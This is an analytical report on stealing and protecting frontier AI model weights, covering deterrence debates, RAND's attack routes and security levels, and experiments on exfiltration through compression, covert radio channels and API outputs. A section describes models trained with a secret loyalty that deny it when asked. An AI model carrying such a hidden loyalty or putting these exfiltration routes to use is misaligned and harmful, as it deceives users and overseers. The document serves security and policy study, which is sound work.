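However, stolen weights lose value quickly. If open-weight models keep improving at the same rate, a 5-point lead falls to about 2.5 points after two months and disappears after four. A thief who needs two months to get the model running misses three-quarters of the total advantage, because the lead is largest in the early months. The lead would last longer if the thief used the model to improve its own AI research, as China does in *AI 2027*, and would disappear sooner if the developer released a better model.

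A thief also has to pay to run the model. RAND's 2024 estimate of under half a US cent per thousand tokens puts a million tokens at less than $5, which a criminal gang writing ransomware could afford. A state might want 10,000 copies doing research continuously. At 50 tokens a second each, they would cost at most about $80 million a year, which is still cheap for a government, provided it can get the chips.

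Getting enough chips to run a stolen model is harder than stealing it. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China may have too few computers to compete with the United States even if both had the same models. In the simplest case, a thief with half the owner's computing power can run half as many copies of the model and get half as much work done.

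But a shortage of chips can also be a reason to steal a model's weights, because the thief doesn't need chips to train the model. Theft may most benefit a country with enough chips to run a frontier model but too few to train one, since a country with hardly any would gain little and one with plenty could build its own.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for a country that tries to win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Rivals may keep pace with an American project if it is vulnerable to espionage, or use military force to stop it if it is secure.

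*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a strategy of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. A state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals. Other powers would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to success, and because every government could expect this, none would openly seek dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

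The attacks would escalate, perhaps from secretly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres or the power stations that supply them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier cases of sabotage between states, including the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Sabotaging the United States or China would be far riskier, since each has a large nuclear arsenal and missiles that can reach the other.

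The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM differs because the sabotage comes before the rival has finished its project. The sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

Deterrence has its own inequality. Let *G* be the prize for winning, *m* the chance that sabotage stops the project, *K* the extra damage a stopped project brings on its owner, and *B* the benefit of holding back. A state will race if:

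(1 − *m*) × *G* > *m* × *K* + *B*

Political scientists at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, made an objection that sets both *K* and *B* to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development itself or sabotage succeeds. If it loses nothing else, the state might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

A state that can't reliably stop a rival's project has to threaten something much worse than stopping it. If the prize is worth 100 and holding back is worth zero, sabotage that works 90% of the time deters the race only if the extra damage exceeds about 11. If sabotage works half the time, the extra damage has to exceed 100.

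*Refining MAIM* (2025) makes this argument in words. Its author, David Abecassis, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence. He doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Engineers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and computers spread across many sites are hard to destroy at once. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. He concludes that the threat would have to extend to other targets and perhaps to general war.

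A delay can still be enough if the lead is short. If the leader is four months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months puts it two months behind its rival, which then stands to win the race. A delay is much less useful against a leader who is years ahead, or who can turn a small lead into a huge one before the attack comes. MIRI's objection is therefore strongest if AI can improve itself very quickly.

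Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND argument by adding costs to *K*. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. Racing would also confirm the state's intentions, and other states would feel justified in escalating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even without stopping superintelligence, since it might at least steer a determined state away from the most dangerous methods. This is more modest, and easier to defend, than claiming that MAIM works as a deterrent.

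Proposals from other RAND researchers would change different terms. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. This would raise *B*, because a state that held back would have reason to expect its rival to do the same. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a period in which AI upsets the balance of power. If both sides could do that, arriving first would be less valuable.

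### Seeing the rival and drawing a line

The inequality assumes that each state knows when its rival is racing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. A state that cannot observe its rival's progress well may fail to act in time, or may attack a project that was no threat.

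The proposal includes inspections, which a state could demand by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat needs a limit that the state can monitor, and the state can't monitor it until it has the inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services will spy on rival projects anyway, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. The first reply weakens the charge of circularity, because states could begin with what their spies tell them. The second is less satisfying, because a policy that encourages states to prepare attacks on one another's data centres makes a mistaken report more dangerous, even if the mistake could have happened without it.

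It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a large number of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI considers this far too late, since the project might succeed before anyone could respond. An earlier limit is hard to set because companies can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may improve after training. A state could also approach the limit in many small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack.

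In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a state could cross a limit on AI research without its rival knowing, so vagueness is more of a problem for AI.

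AI Frontiers, which published Hendrycks's reply and the article on observability, was not an entirely neutral venue for the exchange, because Hendrycks edits it and directs the centre that funds it.

Delaney estimates the probability of the whole argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he puts the chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60%. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. Raising each by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they are an example of how someone can find every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

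### Theft as an alternative to sabotage

Stealing the leader's model may remove the reason to attack its data centres. Delaney argues that a country able to steal weights even late in the race might never fall far enough behind to fear domination, and would then have no need to risk a war.

Better protection for the leader's weights lowers *p* in the thief's calculation and makes theft less attractive. But it also takes away a frightened rival's safest way to keep up, and may hide evidence that would have reassured it. Delaney therefore notes that people who favour MAIM might advise against aiming for level 5, the top of RAND's security scale, so that rivals can see into one another's projects and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles.

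That advice would be reckless if the main danger came from criminals, who could use the same gaps and have no balance of power to preserve. It would also be a heavy burden on a company, which would have to leave its most valuable property within reach of foreign spies for the sake of international stability. Inspections that both countries accept would be better, because a rival could check on a project without being able to copy its weights.

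## Expert assessments of attackers, routes and defences

The thief's calculation used an invented value for *p*, the chance that a theft succeeds. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the best-known attempt to estimate such chances. It lists ways to steal a frontier model's weights, estimates how well five grades of attacker could carry out each one, and describes five matching levels of protection. Dean based his forecast for *AI 2027* on these levels, and journalists were still using them in December 2026 to describe how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models.

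### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The other 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, so more than half the group knew the companies from the inside. Many of those 18 also had an employer that would have to pay to implement any recommendation.

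The researchers collected possible routes from published work and from the interviews. They kept a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. Outsiders can't check that testimony, but without it the list would have missed some of what intelligence agencies do.

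The experts then assessed how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, suggesting changes to draft scores and discussing them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average. RAND overruled experts only where the evidence contradicted them, for example if they called a route infeasible for a kind of attacker that had already used it.

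### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND sorts its 38 routes, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker has not yet found or fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a backdoor in the product that checks logins |
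| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Sending the model a prompt that makes its server run the attacker's code |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from electronic equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving a small device in the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys |
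| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Some attacks take little money or skill. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

A company cannot make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. A company with excellent software can still lose the weights if its engineers take bribes. RAND therefore recommends covering the whole list at one level before moving up to the next.

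The list covers only theft. It includes distillation, because RAND counts imitating a model as a way of stealing it, but leaves out poisoned training data, other tampering and attempts to shut a system down.

### What each grade of attacker could do

RAND grades each operation by its "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The grade describes a single operation rather than the organisation behind it, so a skilled group of hackers may run an OC2 operation against a target it cares little about.

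| Grade | Size of the operation | Who typically runs one |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
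| OC4 | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Many of the world's intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

An insider has much less money than a criminal syndicate but much better access. RAND puts them in the same grade because a company has to spend about the same amount to stop either one.

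These are a few rows from RAND's feasibility table:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt that makes the server run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
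| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a score of 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the real rates. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, plus any particular defence that a route is meant to defeat. For example, the score of 4 for reaching an isolated network assumes that the network really is isolated.

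An attack counts as successful in this table if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. If a theft needs three steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding, the whole theft has only a 34% chance. But if an attacker makes ten independent attempts on a route with a 10% chance, which RAND would score as 1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

The best-resourced states get the top score on 20 of the 38 routes in the table, compared with 9 for an ordinary state operation. Nine routes score 1 for all three lower grades of attacker and become more feasible only for states (RAND's own text gives the number as eight). They include armed break-in, getting a spy hired and using leverage over the organisation itself. A company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore all nine.

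The experts agreed least about the strongest attackers. RAND suspects that the scores for these attackers are too low, since states use some methods for years before anyone discovers them.

The scores for distillation also look dated. RAND gave industrial spies only a 2, and marked the row as one that could change quickly. If Anthropic's allegations about three Chinese companies are correct, rival firms can now extract a great deal from a model through distillation.

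### Five levels of protection

A system reaches one of RAND's security levels if it can probably stop most operations of the matching grade. Level 5 requires only a plausible claim that it can. The researchers usually placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

Level 1 is ordinary good practice, such as logins that need more than a password, records of who opened what, and regular software updates. At level 2, the company applies these measures everywhere, keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. RAND warns that level 2 does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks to a company at that stage.

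Level 3 treats employees as possible attackers. They can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. If one employee in 200 is disloyal, as Dean assumes, two people chosen at random would both be disloyal about once in 40,000 times. The approval rule is weaker in practice, because a spy may be able to choose who approves the request or fool an honest colleague. Level 3 therefore also includes monitoring for unusual behaviour, decoys that reveal an intruder, and an elite outside team that attacks the company to test it.

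At level 4, the company stops relying on software for its most important protections. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave the place that stores the weights, so an intruder who controls every program there still can't copy them quickly. Level 4 also requires confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The company also has to vet its investors and prioritize preventing leaks over its other goals.

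At level 5, the company keeps all copies of the weights, except those that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody may enter the site unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it gives its executives personal protection. If an important system on the isolated network fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it.

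RAND also calls for several independent layers of security: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, two would let through 25%, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These illustrative figures assume the layers are truly independent, which they are not if, for example, one administrator looks after five of them and could switch them all off.

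Even stopping most attacks may not be enough. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a company stopped 95% of them, one of those countries would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

### Protecting what researchers know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this system to algorithmic secrets in 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 routes. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation and approaching former staff. They also warn that the company's own AI tools pose a risk, since a coding assistant that can read everything may show researchers material from projects they have no permission to see.

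Their scores are harder to interpret than those for weights. Each expert answered yes or no on whether a route was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that the experts agreed a route was feasible, not that the attack would nearly always work.

The main defence is to divide up the secrets so that few people know many of them. At level 2, staff informally share secrets only with those who need to know. At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments with code names and lists of authorised people. At level 4, it separates the compartments with encryption, so that even a planted employee can reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Dividing up knowledge this way seriously hampers AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different projects.

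The upper levels would also change employees' lives. At level 4, staff must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report their relationships and take holidays, during which a replacement may notice something odd. The company may plant false information to find out who leaks it. Level 5 bans remote work on the secrets and may require staff to live on site.

The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2. At higher levels, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. Those from intelligence agencies may know about attacks they cannot discuss, or they may be recommending what their old employers did, and an outsider has no good way to tell which.

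A company can protect its secrets and its weights at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets, which would make sense if spies were more likely to go after the weights. The opposite choice would make less sense because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

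On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that both companies were "at or just below" level 3. A Reuters summary, carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not confirm it, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both replied to the Financial Times, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the story. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more to deal with advanced threats from states, and said that protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security that needed public and private cooperation. OpenAI said that security was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Newsit does not report either company disputing the rating.

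*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article about protecting companies' internal models, also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. This agreement makes the report somewhat more credible, but anonymous sources and a general estimate are still weak evidence. RAND says that deciding whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial. Companies also keep their models in several places, including research environments and customer-facing servers, which may not be equally secure.

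Whether a company is "at" or "just below" level 3 affects which attackers it can repel. Newsit concludes that the companies can repel ordinary attacks but are exposed to states with advanced technology. That would be right for a company at level 3, but a company below it may also be vulnerable to criminal syndicates and its own employees, because level 3 adds protection against both. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, goes further than Reuters by placing both companies below a "required" level 3, but RAND's levels are voluntary.

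In April 2025, Dean forecast that American companies would protect their weights at level 3 in 2026, which was about right or slightly optimistic. He also forecast that they would reach levels 4 and 5 in 2027, which is harder and has not happened yet.

Anthropic had already begun to use some measures from the higher levels. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company now trained sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal. It had also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. These steps resemble RAND's requirements for isolation and trusted suppliers. The number of vulnerabilities is hard to judge without knowing how serious they were or how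 many remain.

AI models may also be becoming more attractive to steal. Two days before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though American officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. If a model can help its owner break codes, a foreign intelligence service has a much stronger reason to devote OC5 resources to stealing it.

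### Whether anyone can reach level 5

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could reach level 5 at that time. It did not think that anyone could use products already on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But it deliberately left out of level 5 any measures that would need new scientific research or might turn out to be impossible, so in its view level 5 is mostly a very large engineering project.

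Its experts disagreed much more widely. Some thought the level 3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. The pessimists can point to American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Those cases are a better guide to algorithmic secrets than to weights. A worm can damage a machine without taking any data out, but a thief who wants model weights has to move terabytes out of a place built to release very little. Most employees who use the weights also don't need to read the whole file. RAND chose to study weights partly for these reasons, which make it more plausible that a company could protect its weights well even if it couldn't keep all its methods secret.

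The main obstacle is that companies want to sell access to their models. A model on an isolated network cannot answer customers over the internet, and RAND says more research is needed before a company could serve the public at level 5. It suggests a device that would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers. Until somebody builds one, a company can protect an unreleased model much better than one it sells. Protecting unreleased models is still worthwhile because the newest models are often the most valuable to steal.

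### What security costs in research speed

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. If Dean's estimate of 1,000 daily users is right, a cut on that scale would mean reorganising the whole research staff. Better software could reduce the conflict by letting people run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

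The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Some considered this an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Laboratory work on compressing weights is relevant here because a smaller file takes less time to smuggle out.

A company might reject stricter security because it would slow research. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company is four months ahead of its rivals, a theft would erase that lead, and strict security would slow its research by 20%. Over a year, the company would lose 2.4 months of progress to the slowdown, so strict security would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a theft that year by more than 60 percentage points. If the slowdown were 5%, the threshold would be 15 points.

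This calculation includes only the company's lead and leaves out the harm that a criminal or a hostile state could do with the stolen model, which would fall mostly on other people. A company acting in its own interest will therefore tend to buy too little security, and competition makes this worse. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* argues that the pressure to keep up leads companies to neglect safety and security, and notes that Anthropic cited the same problem when it weakened its safety commitments earlier in 2026.

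A rule that applied to every American company would ease the competitive pressure, because none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it. The rule would not bind developers in other countries, but a foreign rival that depends partly on stealing American models would also be set back if those models became harder to steal.

### Government help and its dangers

RAND expects that a company would need help from the national security community to meet all of level 5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company may need such help to meet levels 4 and 5 for algorithmic secrets. Experts who spoke to the Financial Times want companies to work more closely with the US government, which has classified information about what foreign intelligence services can do. Governments can also investigate a job applicant's background much more thoroughly than an employer can.

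Companies can get some of this expertise by hiring. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers such recruitment, including a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. These hires are a sensible step, since RAND's level 4 calls for a security team with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. However, former officers' experience slowly goes out of date, and they no longer have their agencies' legal powers.

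Asking for more is risky because the government could itself capture the model, and level 5 could make that easier. A government that decides who gets a security clearance can also decide who works on the model and remove employees who might object to its plans, much as happens under OpenBrain's new security rules in *AI 2027*.

Different kinds of government help carry very different risks. A warning that a spy agency has found a flaw in the company's software gives the government no control over the model. Background checks give it some influence over the staff. A government that owns the building, employs the guards and holds one of the keys is close to having the model. A company worried about both foreign spies and its own government should therefore ask for information first and accept shared custody last, preferably under a law that sets out who can overrule whom.

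Refusing all help is also dangerous. A company at level 3 has little protection against a serious foreign operation, and a theft could give the government a reason to take over. For most companies in democracies, the foreign threat is probably more urgent. This could change if a single model became powerful enough to determine who governs.

### Models with a secret loyalty

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still run a model that secretly works for someone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes how a small group could use AI to seize power.

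Some analysts start from the fact that anyone who seizes a country has needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would make those helpers unnecessary. A model that openly obeyed one person would alarm everyone else, so a plotter would prefer one with a secret loyalty. It would behave normally for all its users, pass the tests of the armies and ministries that bought it, and act for the plotter only when it had a good opportunity. If AI systems were by then doing most of the work of building their successors, the model could also pass the loyalty on to them, so the plotter would need to plant it only once.

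This argument holds only if AI becomes capable enough to replace the helpers, the loyalty survives further training and testing, and important institutions rely heavily on models that share it. A country that used models from several independent developers would be harder to capture this way. Today's models are not capable enough to replace the helpers, and the test models in which researchers have planted narrow loyalties are far from able to organise a coup.

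Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mostly about people who already lead companies or governments. An outside group would first have to influence the model's training, most simply through an insider. The insider would add examples in which the model favours the group, and others in which it behaves normally and denies any such preference. The second set is essential because a model that admitted its loyalty when asked would be useless to the group.

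The group could also work through a supplier of training data or software. RAND scores a deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain at 4 for criminals and insiders and 5 for both grades of state operation. RAND was scoring steps towards stealing weights, so the scores suggest that an attacker could get in this way, but not that the attacker could then train a complicated loyalty into a model.

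An attacker could also break in and replace the model's weights with an altered version. The company could detect this by regularly comparing its model with a protected copy, unless the attacker had changed the copy too. An outside group could avoid breaking in by training its own model with a secret loyalty, publishing the weights and waiting for others to use it, though it would have little control over who did.

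An ordinary backdoor needs a signal to activate it, which is difficult to send if the model runs on an isolated military network. A model with a broad secret loyalty could recognise for itself when an action would help its master, so isolation would offer little protection. Such a loyalty is harder to create than a backdoor because the model has to understand the situation instead of responding to a fixed phrase.

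Some defences against theft also help here. Requiring two people to approve a change to the training makes it harder for a lone insider to plant anything, and watching for unusual behaviour may expose him. Reducing the number of people with access gives a spy agency fewer employees to recruit, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might notice what a recruit has done. If the plotter is the chief executive, having a small team he chose himself may help him.

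Compartments create a similar problem. They stop an employee from learning all the company's methods, but they may also stop an honest employee from seeing enough of the training to realise that something is wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, but this would help only if someone could still see enough to report a problem.

Independent auditors could fill part of this gap. Amodei has proposed placing outside experts inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, to check whether the companies follow their security rules. Each auditor would be another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe. But auditors would not owe their jobs to the chief executive, which makes them particularly useful against a plot started by the company's own leaders.

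## Technical experiments on copying and altering models

RAND's scores are opinions about how well an attack would go. Researchers have tried a few of these attacks, though usually on models far smaller than the ones most worth stealing. RAND's experts disagreed about whether limiting how fast data can leave the system would do much to protect the weights, and the researchers' results bear on that question.

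### How long it takes to copy a model out

The time needed to copy a model out is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the thief can send data. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (weights) and each takes up one byte, or eight bits. The file is then eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 million bits a second moves it in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At a tenth of that speed the copy takes nine days, and at a hundredth it takes three months.

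Restricting the connection makes a model's weights take longer to steal, but a thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much the file can be compressed. Companies compress their own models only moderately, because a compressed model still has to answer customers quickly. A thief can compress the model much more and repair the damage to it later with some extra training.

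The researchers tried this on two small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compressed each to several sizes, retrained it briefly and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
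| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model's exam score fell by less than two points at 14-fold compression, which the researchers round up to 16-fold. Repairing the model took one billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original developer used. The exam score slightly understates the damage, since the model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose by about an eighth.

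The larger model did worse even though the researchers compressed it less. They also gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is hard to tell whether its size or the reduced training was the cause. They suspect that large models are easier to compress. When they compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160, the reconstructed weights stayed close to the originals. But they did not test whether the reconstructed model could still do anything useful, so the 160-fold figure is only tentative evidence.

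These reductions also start from 16 bits per parameter. The trillion-parameter model in the example above already uses 8, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make the file seven times smaller, not 14, and cut the 22 hours to a little over three.

### An intruder who is already inside

The study assumes that the intruder can already read the unencrypted weights on the server. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to gain that access, the question RAND's experts spent most of their effort on.

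The imagined target is roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each. The researchers allow the intruder up to 200,000 fake customer accounts and assume that a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. With those limits, their formula gives these times:

| What each customer receives in a day | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
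| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

One image a day helps the intruder more than the compression does, because it makes the daily traffic 51 times larger. A company can therefore defend itself fairly cheaply, as the researchers also recommend, by keeping its language model on separate servers from those that produce images and sound and allowing very little data between them. An intruder on the language model's server would then need about six months instead of four days.

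Some of the assumptions favour the intruder. The assumed 200,000 accounts are ten times as many as Anthropic found in the proxy network described earlier. With 20,000 accounts, every duration in the table would be ten times longer. The assumed 32-fold compression is also slightly greater than the 28-fold compression that lowered the small model's score by eight points.

The assumed chance of detection matters even more. The researchers assume a 0.1% chance each day that the company notices the intruder. At that rate, an intruder copying the full file through text and images would escape notice 89% of the time, so compression would hardly be necessary. At 5% a day, the intruder would almost always fail with the full file but succeed 83% of the time with the compressed one. Compression therefore helps most against a company that watches its network reasonably well.

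In the formula, the daily chance of detection does not depend on how much data the intruder sends. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to compress the model on the company's own machines, which someone might notice.

The researchers tried three defences that change the weights. One trained the model to resist compression, but made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An intruder can reverse much of this rearrangement mathematically. The researchers quickly got one rearranged layer working again, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

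The most successful method was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the company stored that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. Nobody in the study tried to remove it on purpose, as a careful thief would. The owner also needs to examine the stolen weights to read the mark. It could help in a lawsuit against a rival firm or after criminals publish a model, but a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to hand over its copy.

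### Recovering one layer from the answers

Someone with no access to the server can still learn a little about a model's weights by querying the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. OpenAI had given them permission and confirmed the results.

A language model's last layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token the model could produce next. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, but its list of scores contains no more information than the short list it came from. Anyone who collects enough lists of scores will therefore find that each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before this happens equals the length of the internal list, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. With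 more calculation, the same data yield the layer itself, except for a linear transformation that can't be determined from the scores.

Carlini and colleagues also found the length of the internal list in two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do so, to keep the weights secure.

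In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model on which the researchers tested their method, the recovered layer holds about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or 2%. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for the layer itself. Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's answers, is more promising for a rival, though *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes the students as usually much weaker than their teachers.

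The experiment led OpenAI and Google to change their services to block its method or make it more expensive. The method relied on two features that seemed harmless, one that let customers make particular tokens more or less likely and another that showed them the model's probabilities. Honest customers also had uses for these features, so the changes made the services less useful to them.

### A chip that leaks by radio

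An attacker who tampers with a device's hardware can steal its model without breaking in later. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, imagine a small wireless device whose designer or manufacturer has secretly altered its chip. Whenever the device sends ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, the altered circuit hides one byte of the model in the signal. Someone else within range gradually collects the whole model, and the intended recipient notices nothing.

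The researchers built the transmitter and the eavesdropper's receiver and sent four kinds of model between them. The hidden channel carried about 3,105 bytes a second. Their largest model, which recognises objects in photographs, is only 22 megabytes and took about two hours to send with a clear signal. With a weaker signal, the eavesdropper needed nine copies to correct the errors, and sending them would take nearly 18 hours.

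A one-terabyte model would take about ten years at the same speed, and a compressed version of it about 18 months. The eavesdropper would also have to stay within Wi-Fi range of the server, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors. The server would have to use Wi-Fi, but servers in a data centre normally communicate by cable. The prototype didn't include an AI chip, because the circuit board had no room for one, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside.

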